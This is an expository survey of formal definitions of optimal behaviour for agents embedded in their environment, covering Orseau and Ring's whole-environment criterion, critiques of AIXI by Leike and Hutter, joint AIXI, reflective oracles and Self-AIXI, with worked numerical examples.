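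*Agency in Conway's Game of Life* poses a problem of the same form. The grid has $10^{30}$ rows and $10^{30}$ columns. The designer sets the cells in a square at one corner, $10^{20}$ cells on a side, without seeing the rest, which start at random. The designer wants the whole grid to resemble a giant smiley face after $10^{60}$ steps. In the criterion's terms, utility is the resemblance to the face, and all the discount weight is on the last step.

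No corner pattern can succeed in every case. If the opposite corner contains the same pattern rotated by 180 degrees and the rest of the grid is empty, the grid will always keep that symmetry, which a smiley face lacks. Such a grid is so improbable that it has a negligible effect on a ranking by expected value. The essay suggests that a successful pattern would have to perceive, think and act much as an AI does. Several readers replied that a fixed procedure for clearing away debris might be enough. Nobody knows whether either would work. Orseau and Ring's definition applies to both because it compares patterns only by what they lead to.

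### Two programs and a shield

A small example shows how the ranking depends on each part of the definition. Let step 1 be the first step whose utility counts, and let the discount weight of step $t$ be $(1-g)\,g^{t-1}$, where $g$ is between 0 and 1. This is geometric discounting, scaled so that the weights add to 1.

Program A earns a utility of 1 in each step it is alive, and it survives each step with probability 0.5. Program B spends step 1 building a shield. It earns nothing in that step but is certain to survive it. From step 2 on, it earns 1 in each step it is alive and survives each step with probability 0.9. Once either program is dead, utility stays at 0. The table gives the first four steps for $g = 0.9$ and the total over all steps.

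| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount weight | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1 |
| Expected utility of A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Weighted, A | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| Expected utility of B | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | |
| Weighted, B | 0 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.059 | 0.47 |

The recursion gives the totals directly. The value of A is the weight of the first step, plus 0.5 times $g$ times the same value again, because with probability 0.5 the program faces an identical future one step later. Solving for the value, and doing the same for B, gives

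$$V(A) = \frac{1-g}{1-0.5g} \qquad\qquad V(B) = \frac{g\,(1-g)}{1-0.9g}$$

At $g = 0.9$, A has a value of about 0.18 and B about 0.47, so B is better. At $g = 0.5$, the values are about 0.67 and 0.45, so A is better. The ranking changes at a $g$ of about 0.63, even though the environment stays the same. At $g = 0.5$, the first step carries half of the total weight and B earns nothing in it, so even a perfect shield would give B a value of only 0.5.

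Now let A take 400 bits and B 1,000. A limit $\tilde{l}$ of 500 bits excludes B and leaves A, which at $g = 0.9$ has less than half of B's value. But the limit applies only to the initial program, which can grow beyond 500 bits once it runs. Let a third program, C, take 450 bits and use step 1 to generate B's code. C earns nothing in that step and, because it has no shield, survives with probability 0.5. If it survives, B runs from step 2. The value of C is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 0.21, so the designer does better to choose C than A.

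The utility function can also ignore whether the program survives. If utility is 1 whenever a shield is standing, and the shield outlasts the program that built it, then B's death doesn't affect its value. At $g = 0.9$, program B has value 0.9 and A has value 0.

### What Orseau and Ring claim for the criterion

Orseau and Ring write that the equation "precisely represents the goal" of people trying to build artificial general intelligence in the real world. Such people can choose only the initial program, within a limit on its length in bits. They care what happens after it starts running, and they cannot assume that the machine will last, that its code will stay unchanged, or that it will have time to finish a calculation. The equation accounts for all of this. Whether it represents their goal precisely also depends on $u$ and $\gamma$, which it takes as given. Two teams that want different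 things, or that weigh the future differently, have different best programs, as A and B do.

An embedded agent changes its environment whenever it computes, because computing uses memory, time and energy. To predict the results of its actions exactly, it would also have to predict the effects of making that prediction, which seems to lead to an endless regress. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents that approve changes to themselves by proof, and warn that careless rules for such reasoning can lead to inconsistency or block obviously good changes. Orseau and Ring's definition avoids the regress because it does not require the agent to rank programs. Each program has a value that already reflects the effects of its own computation, and the best program is the one with the highest value. That program may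 reason about itself a great deal or not at all, depending on which works better in its environment.

They also argue that because the environment computes the agent, the agent's decisions are results of the environment's computation on the initial bits. Genuine choice, they write, belongs only to the processes that fix the first program, such as its programmers. But they add that the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent ultimately arises from the environment's initial conditions. This weakens their claim about the programmers, whose choices are also results of the environment's computation. It also lets one ask which environments would most probably have produced a given string of bits that forms an intelligent agent. This question can't be asked in the dualistic model, where the agent simply exists from the first step.

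Orseau told Muehlhauser that even a dualistic agent can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its body, if its model includes the body in the environment and leaves out only the brain. The model is fairly safe if nothing can break, age, drug or heat the brain. Otherwise, the agent may come to compute differently than it expects, and Orseau thinks future AI systems will face an enormous number of attempts to alter their code. The 2012 paper acknowledges that for narrow AI, the new framework may be a step backward from bounded optimality, because hiding the exchange of actions and observations makes it harder to reason about what the agent does.

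### The unknown environment distribution

Solving the equation requires knowing $\rho$, the probabilities with which one state of the real world follows another. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight" into it. As an example of a relevant fact, they note that the universe allows intelligent agents to persist as patterns over long stretches of space and time, partly because the agents have protective skulls. A designer would need to know many such facts to choose a program safely, because every program fails in some environment.

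The equation still applies when the designer is unsure what the environment is like, because $\rho$ can be a mixture of candidate environments. Suppose that the designer in the shield example does not know whether the shield works. At $g = 0.9$, B is worth 0.47 if it works. If it fails, so that B's chance of surviving each step from step 2 on is 0.5, B is worth 0.16, slightly less than A's 0.18. Weighting B's two values by their probabilities makes B the better choice as long as the shield has more than about a 6 per cent chance of working. But the designer still has to estimate that chance, and for a real machine would have to make the same kind of judgement about everything that might affect its future. Orseau and Ring propose starting from a universal distribution and biasing it with all relevant human knowledge, but they give no method for doing so.

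Hibbard attributes the gap to how few assumptions the framework makes, which is also what he most admires about it. These minimal assumptions let it express any way of embedding an agent in an environment and any way the agent might change. Hibbard's own agents keep a record of observations and infer from it the most probable model of their environment. Orseau and Ring's equation merges the observation with the agent and has nothing that corresponds to this inference. Hibbard calls the framework elegant but concludes that it cannot be the basis of a solution for agents that change and are part of their world.

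## The objection that the criterion says too little

Critics of the whole-environment criterion mostly accept that it covers every embedded agent. They object that it does so by assuming almost nothing, so a designer who accepts it learns hardly anything about what a good agent is like. Parts of this objection hold up when tested formally, but others apply just as much to AIXI and so have little to do with embedding.

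### A designer outside the universe

MIRI objects that Orseau and Ring define optimality from the standpoint of a sort of superintelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. Embedded agents can't leave the universe to work out how they should think. MIRI wants a theory of rational belief for agents inside the world, with foundations as strong as those that Bayesian probability gives dualistic agents.

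One answer is that the criterion can define the best initial program without giving a way to find it. Like the best chess program that Russell and Subramanian discuss, the best initial program exists whether or not anyone can find it.

MIRI's essay already accepts that an abstract model nobody would ever run can help explain something that also matters for programs people can run. It adds that the answers to its own puzzles don't need to run either. But MIRI worries that an idealisation can remove the very thing one wanted to understand. AIXI is informative about agents that roughly carry out Bayesian updating on a roughly adequate set of hypotheses, but it doesn't cover how embedded agents should reason about a world that contains their own reasoning.

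The essay's example is a mapmaker who has to draw the final route of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so any map the mapmaker draws will be false. A designer inside the universe might face the same difficulty, unlike a designer outside it, whose forecasts nobody inside can read. For example, a trading firm might announce which of two programs it expects to earn more, and a competitor might then prepare so thoroughly against that program that the other would do better. The announcement would be wrong whichever program the firm named. The criterion would still have an answer, because after the announcement one of the two programs would be the better one to install, but the firm couldn't announce that answer without changing it.

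The reply therefore defends the definition without giving MIRI what it asked for. The value $V(\pi_1)$ is a score for a whole program, and two programs with the same score may reason in completely different ways. An engineer needs such a score to compare two candidate programs, but explaining what an agent smaller than its world ought to believe requires a different theory.

### Few assumptions and few conclusions

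Wyeth and Hutter write that Orseau and Ring's model makes so few assumptions that they "are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence". The same lack of assumptions leads to Hibbard's complaint that the framework gives no way to calculate the numbers in $\rho$.

Hibbard's analysis of matching pennies shows how much depends on those numbers. In each round, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Hibbard showed that if both follow deterministic rules over many rounds, the game is a race for computing resources, because a player with enough of them can learn to predict the other and win every time. He also simulated the game with players that predicted each other from lookup tables, which started at the same length, grew when their player won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings,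 one player ended up with all the resources and the other could never recover. A player that chooses heads or tails at random, with equal probability, wins half its games against any opponent.

Let $\rho$ describe this game against an opponent that can predict every deterministic program of at most $\tilde{l}$ bits, and let utility be the share of games won. Any deterministic program is worth close to 0, and the random player is worth 0.5. If the opponent instead always plays heads, the best program is a single line of code. The criterion gives a definite answer in both cases, but everything that determines the answer is in the description of the opponent.

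Expected utility theory is open to the same objection, since it can't be used to recommend a choice without probabilities and utilities. Economists and statisticians have still derived many useful results from it by adding assumptions about particular kinds of choice. Theorems about what the best programs in some class of environments have in common could make the whole-environment criterion useful in the same way. Orseau and Ring's two-button result is one such theorem, because it identifies environments in which random choice beats every deterministic agent.

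Hibbard added his assumptions to the agent's design instead. His agents have separate actions and observations, and they learn models of both themselves and the environment. The self-model is meant to help an agent judge upgrades. An agent with limited computing power can't do this by looking ahead, because it can't simulate in real time what it would work out with more power. Hibbard's agent therefore calculates how well things turned out after each earlier point in its history, treats those results as further observations, and learns to predict them. These assumptions give Hibbard formulas that an agent can compute, at least approximately, but they also bring back a boundary between agent and environment, which Orseau and Ring had worked to remove.

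### Every program is best somewhere

One objection is that the criterion by itself excludes no program, since every program is optimal in some environment. For any initial program $p$, one can build an environment that reads the agent's first bits and sets utility in every later step to 1 if they spell out $p$ and to 0 otherwise. In this environment, $p$ is the only optimal program. Swapping the 0 and the 1 makes $p$ the worst possible program, with all the others tied for best.

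Leike and Hutter use the same device against AIXI. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. Their environment can respond only to what the agent does, but an environment that can read code could also punish every program whose code contains an odd number of ones.

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This test compares policies without choosing a single environment, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy passes it when the environments include all the computable ones. Suppose a second policy did at least as well as the first in every environment and better in at least one. The two must choose different actions after some history. Some environment reproduces that history, then gives reward 1 forever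 if the next action is the first policy's choice and 0 forever otherwise. The second policy does worse there, which contradicts the assumption. The proof is shorter for initial programs, because an environment whose rewards depend on the program's code can reward only $p$ from the start.

The opposite difficulty arises when the designer knows the whole environment. If the environment is also deterministic, the designer can work out the best sequence of outputs beforehand and store it as a list. A program that reads out this list doesn't observe or learn anything. No program that calculates its outputs can do better, and one that calculates too slowly will do worse. Few people would call the list-reading program intelligent, but the criterion ranks it first because it ranks programs by their results, even when the designer did the thinking beforehand.

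If the environment involves chance, the list has to become a table with an output for every possible history. Leike and Hutter prove that such tables can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score on Legg's intelligence measure. The table copies AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps. After that, the program can do anything, because the remaining discount weights are tiny. Under geometric discounting with discount factor $g$, the loss is at most $g^k$. For $g = 0.9$, a table that covers 44 steps keeps the loss below 0.01.

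With two possible percepts per step, a table covering 44 steps needs about 18 trillion entries, which fill about two terabytes even at one bit each. For $g = 0.99$ the table must cover 459 steps, and the number of entries has 139 digits. Orseau and Ring's limit of $\tilde{l}$ bits rules such tables out, so a designer who wants similar results has to find a short program that calculates good outputs when it needs them. The length limit therefore gives the criterion some content of its own, at least when the environment is varied enough and the agent cares about a distant enough future. It adds little in an empty Game of Life grid, where the best way to preserve the heart is still a block of four cells.

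### A fault older than embedding

The criterion's answer depends on $\rho$, and taking $\rho$ to be the universal distribution still requires choosing a universal computer. This choice matters little for prediction. If the true sequence is deterministic and computable, changing the computer changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. The choice can matter far more for action, and Leike and Hutter show that it can leave AIXI with nearly the lowest possible intelligence score.

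The proof uses a construction called a dogmatic prior. It takes any computable policy, for example "always press the left button", and defines an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture as long as the agent follows this policy, but pays zero reward forever after the first departure from it. A new mixture then gives this environment 100 times the weight of the ordinary one. While the agent keeps pressing the left button, both environments predict the same percepts, so no evidence shifts the weights. The agent remains about 99 per cent sure that a departure would end all reward, so it values any other action at less than 0.01. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from pressing the left button, it never tries anything else.

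The new mixture is still universal, because it still gives every computable environment some weight. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and scores a third, although random guessing would score a half. The agent learns to predict correctly what its own policy will earn, but it never finds out what the alternatives would have earned.

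For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, a different universal computer makes all policies equally good. When the agent has two actions, every program for this computer begins with $m$ bits, one for each step, that determine whether the environment receives the agent's action or the opposite one. All these strings have the same weight, so on average the agent's actions make no difference to what it perceives.

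Leike and Hutter call both computers unnatural, but a natural one is hard to define. One suggestion is to accept a computer only if it and some standard computer can each imitate the other with a short translation program. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, the computer behind the dogmatic prior described here would pass this test if the dogma is simple, because it needs only about 7 extra bits to run the standard computer's programs and the translation in the other direction is then short. The suggestion also leaves open which computer should be the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by looking for a stable distribution over all universal computers, based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that none exists.

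The whole-environment criterion inherits the problem. Suppose $\rho$ gives 99 per cent of its weight to an environment that gives a reward of 1 if the initial program is $p$ and 0 otherwise, and distributes the rest as the universal distribution does. If installing a program leaves these weights unchanged, $p$ is worth at least 0.99 and every other program at most 0.01, so any program is optimal under some universal distribution. AIXI has the same problem without being embedded, so embedding is unlikely to be the cause. Orseau and Ring's suggestion of biasing the universal distribution with human knowledge would remove the absurd cases, since no engineer believes in a universe that rewards one particular string of bits. But the engineer's knowledge would then supply the sensible weights that the universal distribution was supposed to provide.

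### A different computer, a different answer

Theories of optimal behaviour can address actions, policies or whole agents. An action theory, such as AIXI, specifies the best action in each situation. A policy theory specifies the best rule for choosing actions when other parts of the world may read that rule and respond to it. An agent theory specifies the best physical agent, so memory and computing time count too. Space-time embedded intelligence is an agent theory, although its intermediate version, in which the environment can rewrite the program but does not run it, is closer to a policy theory. Action theories have had by far the most practical success, in fields such as game playing and robotics, while space-time embedded intelligence does not seem to have led to any algorithm.

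The criterion may say too little partly because its answers depend on arbitrary details. The set of computable functions stays the same if mathematicians change the number of symbols on a Turing machine's tape, or replace the machine with a quite different model of computation. The best initial program is much more sensitive to such changes. A string of bits that works well on one universal machine is likely to be meaningless on another, and the best pattern in the Game of Life probably resembles neither machine's best program.

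Two people who start with different prior probabilities usually come to agree if they see enough of the same data. Under the whole-environment criterion, an arbitrary prior may never be corrected in this way, because the designer chooses the program once, before it has seen any data. A program that is best on average over many candidate universes may fail to run in ours. In practice, engineers avoid this by building in a lot of local knowledge, such as which sensors the machine has and which programming language it uses.

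The criterion is also hard to approximate. Developers train neural networks by slightly adjusting millions of numbers in whatever direction improves the result. The criterion selects the best string of bits, and changing one bit of a working program tends to break it, so a search cannot rely on small changes to find better programs. Evolutionary algorithms come closest to applying the criterion directly. They vary whole designs in a physics simulator and keep those that do best. But a simulator never matches the real world exactly, so the winners may do badly outside it, and evolutionary algorithms have fallen well behind methods that train by gradual adjustment.

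However, dependence on the machine is partly a virtue. In Russell and Subramanian's mail-sorting example, doubling the machine's speed changed which program was best, so a definition that gave the same answer for both machines would be wrong about one of them. Critics can fairly ask for a property that good programs keep when the machine changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed, is an attempt to define one. A program that has this property still has it on a machine that is three times slower, or on a different kind of machine that simulates the first with a constant slowdown.

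That tolerance does not extend to all models of computation. A Turing machine with two tapes can check whether a string of $n$ symbols reads the same backwards in a number of steps proportional to $n$, but a machine with one tape needs a number proportional to $n^2$, so no constant factor makes up the difference for long strings. The choice of machine also matters when program length is limited. A program for one machine can run on another if it comes with an interpreter, but a designer limited to 500 bits can't include a 1,000-bit interpreter.

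Embedding also makes constant factors harder to ignore. Russell and Subramanian's definition makes the machine $k$ times faster and leaves the environment unchanged. In the Game of Life, the same rules drive the program and everything around it, and no influence can cross more than one cell per step. Nobody can make a pattern run four times faster without also speeding up the gliders that could damage it. An engineer can install a faster chip in a real robot, but the chip may use more power and give off more heat, which changes the environment. The whole-environment criterion can't ignore constant factors until someone defines what it means to speed up a program whose computer is part of the environment.

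### What an optimal policy reveals

If every program is optimal in some environment, calling a program optimal without specifying the environment gives little information about it. Two recent papers show how much one can infer from optimality when the agent is not part of its environment.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only a system's outward behaviour, which they call its policy. They pair it with an environment in which a success may or may not happen at each step, and the optimal policy is the one most likely to achieve at least one success. They prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when there is some environment and goal for which it alone is optimal. A thermostat meets this condition, and so does a machine that prints the digits of pi whatever happens around it. McGregor and colleagues conclude that their work casts doubt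 on attempts to separate agents from non-agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task.

Restricting the choice of policies changes the result. In one puzzle, an absent-minded driver must take the second motorway exit to get home but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never turns off, he misses both. Turning off with probability one half gets him home a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do without memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt this puzzle to show that a random policy can be uniquely optimal among policies without memory. For embedded programs, the distinction between deterministic and random policies disappears, since an environment that reads code can reward one particular randomising program and no other.

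Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, put a number on what an optimal policy reveals. Their environment has $n$ states, and the agent can take any of $m$ actions in each state. Each action leads to the next state with certain probabilities, which the observer does not know. The observer starts with a uniform prior, which treats all possible sets of these probabilities as equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal for a given reward. They prove that this provides exactly

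$$I = n \log_2 m$$

bits of information about the environment. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, it provides 20 bits.

The policies have no memory and always take the same action in the same state, so there are $m^n$ of them, or about a million in the example. The first step of the proof shows that each policy is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments. For any two policies, swapping the effects of their actions wherever they differ creates an environment in which the second policy produces exactly the results that the first produced in the original. The swap matches the environments where the first policy is best with those where the second is best, without changing the volume they occupy. The second step shows that ties are negligible. The difference in value between two policies is a smooth function of the transition probabilities, of a kind that is either zero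 everywhere or nonzero almost everywhere, and Harwood and colleagues construct an environment where it is not zero. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to one of $m^n$ equal parts, and the logarithm of $m^n$ is $n \log m$.

The number of bits is the same for any reward that depends only on the state, provided some states give more reward than others. It is also the same whether the agent maximises discounted, average or total reward, apart from a minor exception when only one step counts. The prior need not be uniform either, as long as relabelling the actions doesn't change it. Earlier work by the Causal Incentives Working Group showed that one can extract an approximate model of the whole environment from a policy that succeeds at a wide range of goals. Harwood and colleagues need only one goal, but they learn much less about the environment. The environment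 in the example has 360 independent transition probabilities, so 20 bits is about an eighteenth of a bit for each.

Writing the policy down also takes exactly twenty bits, two for each of the 10 states. The theorem is therefore compatible with an agent that is only a table of actions. As Harwood and colleagues stress, it concerns how much information an optimal policy carries and leaves open what form that information takes. The theorem also depends on the observer's initial ignorance. If the observer already knows the environment, as with the fixed list of outputs, the observer learns nothing new from the policy.

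Neither paper applies directly to embedded agents, because both model the policy and the environment separately. Harwood and colleagues' proof depends on this separation because it swaps the effects of two actions and leaves everything else unchanged. If the environment also responded to a program's heat or code, two programs could take the same actions and still have different values, and the swap would no longer show that they are best equally often.

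### Settling for good enough

A more radical response is to give up on optimality for embedded agents. An agent much smaller than its world can't know enough to do the best possible thing, so perhaps it can only be good enough, or improve over time. Leike and Hutter compared several notions of optimality for dualistic agents, including two that formalise improvement over time.

| Notion | What it requires | Difficulty |
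|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest value in the environment the agent is actually in | Someone must know that environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No rival is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy qualifies |
| Highest intelligence score | The highest value in a universal mixture | The winner depends on the universal computer |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall from the best value still attainable goes to zero | No policy achieves it in all computable environments |
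| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of that shortfall over time goes to zero | AIXI fails, but an agent with added exploration succeeds |

The whole-environment criterion is closest to the first row if $\rho$ describes the real world, and to the third if $\rho$ is a universal mixture. The last row is the most promising version of "better over time". Leike and Hutter consider it the only notion on their list that is neither trivial nor unattainable, but they doubt that it is a good one. The shortfall is relative to the best value the agent can still attain, so an agent can meet the standard by entering a trap, a part of the environment with very low rewards and no way out. Once inside, it can attain hardly anything, so the shortfall is close to zero. The agent that achieves weak asymptotic optimality also has to explore so much that it takes actions it believes are very likely to be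 extremely harmful or dangerous.

Both defects are worse for an embedded agent. Its own destruction is such a trap, because no later choice makes any difference. Stronger guarantees exist for some environments where no mistake is permanent and the agent's horizon keeps growing, but an environment that can break or rewrite the agent is not one of them. The whole-environment criterion avoids the problem because it counts all utility from the first step. A program that destroys itself while exploring loses the utility it would otherwise have produced, while one that improves itself gets credit for the improvement, as program C did in the shield example.

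"Good enough" needs a scale and a threshold. The criterion can supply the scale, since a designer can accept any program whose value is within some margin of the best, or above a fixed value. Checking the margin requires an estimate of the best value, which is usually unavailable. A fixed value is easier to check, but the designer still needs $\rho$ to estimate $V(\pi_1)$. A lower standard makes it easier to find a program, but the designer still needs to know how the world will respond to it.

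## Optimality defined from the agent's own beliefs

Applying the whole-environment criterion requires someone to specify the environment distribution. A rival line of work instead uses the agent's own beliefs about what will happen. The agent revises these beliefs as it learns, and it is optimal if it always chooses the best action according to them. AIXI already meets this definition, but it has no beliefs about itself. Several researchers have therefore extended the beliefs so that the agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts and treats both as products of one world.

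### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct version, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as given and assigns probabilities only to the percepts that follow them. Joint AIXI applies the universal distribution to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, as if one unknown program generated both. Like ordinary AIXI, it chooses actions to maximise expected reward.

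To predict the next percept $e$ after history $h$ and action $a$, joint AIXI averages over all its hypotheses $\nu_i$:

$$\xi(e \mid ha) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid ha), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi(ha)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the initial weight of a hypothesis, and $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability it assigns to the record up to and including action $a$. Because the action is part of the record, each action the agent considers shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it.

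Suppose that two hypotheses have equal weight after history $h$. Under the pessimistic one, the agent presses a button with probability 0.9, and pressing it yields a reward with probability 0.2. Under the optimistic one, the agent presses it with probability 0.3, and pressing it yields a reward with probability 0.8. When evaluating a press, AIXI would keep the weights equal and expect a reward with probability 0.5. Joint AIXI multiplies the weights by 0.9 and 0.3 and rescales them to 0.75 and 0.25, so it expects a reward with probability 0.35. Joint AIXI values an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action, which makes it a kind of evidential decision theorist. It doesn't do the same for actions it intends to take later, so Wyeth and Hutter call it somewhat short-sighted.

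As an aside, they describe another mixture, which reweights the hypotheses only by how well each has predicted the percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's mixture do.

### Learning to predict a copying machine

The simplest test is an environment that copies each action back as the next percept. The agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. A person would see the pattern within a few rounds, and AIXI learns it too. If the copying environment has a weight of one in a thousand in AIXI's mixture, the probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence of actual percepts never falls below one in a thousand, so the probability of each new correct percept must approach 1.

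Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the total probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts falls to zero. They adapt a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about sequences in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) explains how an adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the odd bits, so that the probability given to the correct bit stays clearly below 1 at infinitely many even positions. If that probability is at most 0.9 each time, the total is below 0.00003 after 100 such positions.

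The missing probability goes to the possibility that the record ends. Some programs in the universal distribution may stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the record ends. Normalisation removes this remainder by dividing each probability by their sum. For example, if the correct percept has probability 0.60 and the wrong one 0.01, normalisation raises the correct one to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter carry over another theorem from the 2011 paper to show that, after normalisation, the probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the agent does, as long as the interaction continues. The copying environment is one of these, so the missing probability there can't be going to the wrong percept.

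The positive theorem covers only deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance. It also does not establish the fast convergence that researchers have proved for AIXI.

Neither theorem shows how joint AIXI would behave, because both allow an adversary to pick the actions. Wyeth and Hutter made this assumption because it is hard to guarantee anything about choices that the agent's own hypotheses don't cover. In practice, the agent would pick its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever choose a sequence that makes its predictions fail. In the copying environment, an agent that settled on always choosing 1 would get the highest reward and be easy to predict, but nobody has proved that joint AIXI would do this. Leike and Hutter's agent that only ever presses the left button shows that even accurate prediction wouldn't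 guarantee good choices.

### An oracle for programs that consult it

Joint AIXI can't describe itself because, like AIXI, it is harder to compute than its own hypotheses. Letting the hypotheses consult an ordinary oracle, a device that answers questions no program can answer, doesn't solve this. Kusum notes that the ideal predictor for these stronger hypotheses is again harder to compute than they are. Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid the problem by sometimes answering at random.

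A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program, an input and a threshold $p$. The program may use random bits and may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and no if that probability is less than $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains how this avoids paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be false. If the oracle instead says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, a case in which the oracle may give either answer.

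The oracle also assigns output probabilities to programs that may never finish. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle treats it as outputting 1 with some fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. Every program therefore defines a complete set of probabilities, and anyone with access to the oracle can find them by repeatedly halving the range. Ten questions are enough to find a probability to within about a thousandth.

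With this oracle, a program can estimate the predictions of a universal mixture of all the programs that use the oracle, and work out which action has the highest expected reward. If two actions are tied, it can use the oracle's output to choose between them. An agent that takes this mixture as its beliefs and acts optimally by them is therefore one of the programs in the mixture.

Researchers at MIRI used this result to build reflective AIXI, whose environments can contain other agents of the same kind. Realizability now holds for the agent's own actions too, so it no longer has to treat them as if an adversary had picked them. Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so a program can approximate reflective AIXI by steadily improving its guesses. Researchers have shown this for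 AIXI only when it may choose actions slightly worse than the best. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat its own improvement.

Reflective oracles also solve the problem of the copying machine. Kusum considers a hypothesis that follows the copying rule for every percept and repeats the predictor's own forecast for every action. The ordinary universal predictor's forecasts are too hard to compute for its class to include this hypothesis, but the reflective predictor's class includes it with a fixed positive weight. Since the hypothesis matches the predictor's forecasts for actions and is always right about percepts, the total probability that the predictor gives to the correct percepts never falls below that weight. The predictor therefore learns to copy, even if an adversary picks every action.

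Kusum extends the proof to environments that involve chance, and to rules that only place upper and lower limits on a probability. If a rule takes 100 bits to describe, including a fixed overhead, the expected number of forecasts that miss the permitted range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. It is still unknown whether the ordinary predictor can learn rules that involve chance.

### Players who predict one another

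Two agents that try to predict each other face a circular problem. Suppose agents A and B each have a list of policies the other might follow. If A's best reply is missing from B's list, we can add it. But the longer list changes B's beliefs and therefore B's best reply, which may now be missing from A's list. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, after Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 condition that each player's beliefs must give some weight to what the others actually do.

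Small solutions are easy to find. One example, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the set of policies that cooperate until a chosen round or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies the other is following, one of these policies is a best reply. But players who consider only these policies couldn't learn to predict an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting.

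Wyeth and colleagues prove that the policies computable with a reflective oracle form a much larger solution. This class includes every computable policy and the best replies to beliefs about the whole class. If players with such beliefs repeat a known game, their play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. When the players don't know the game, Wyeth and colleagues add exploration through Thompson sampling. Each player draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. The probability that a player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of a best reply then converges to 1.

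In Hibbard's version of matching pennies, the player with more computing resources learned to predict the other. Here neither player can outcompute the other, and players who care almost only about the current round come to choose heads and tails with equal probability, although their decision rule doesn't require them to randomise. The result depends on all players using the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call critical.

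### An agent that predicts its own policy

Reflective AIXI still plans as AIXI does, by assuming that it will make the best choice at every later step. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own behaviour instead. They drew on game-playing systems such as MuZero, which search ahead before each move and train a neural network to predict the moves that the search selects. This lets the system reuse the results of earlier searches.

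Self-AIXI has two mixtures. $\xi$ covers the environments it might be in, and $\zeta$ covers the policies it might be following. After each step it updates $\xi$ on the percept and $\zeta$ on its own action. It then chooses

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a} Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a)$$

where $Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h, a)$ is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. Each choice is at least as good as continuing with the predicted policy. The agent then learns from that choice, which changes the prediction, and the next choice can improve on it again.

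Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI by AIXI's standard. In every environment that $\xi$ covers, the expected difference between the best value attainable under $\xi$ and Self-AIXI's value converges to zero. They also tested practical approximations of both agents, and Self-AIXI's did better than AIXI's in three environments and equally well in two.

The proof requires $\zeta$ to cover Self-AIXI's policy. Catt and colleagues left open which classes of policies meet this condition, and Wyeth and colleagues later showed that the class of policies computable with a reflective oracle does.

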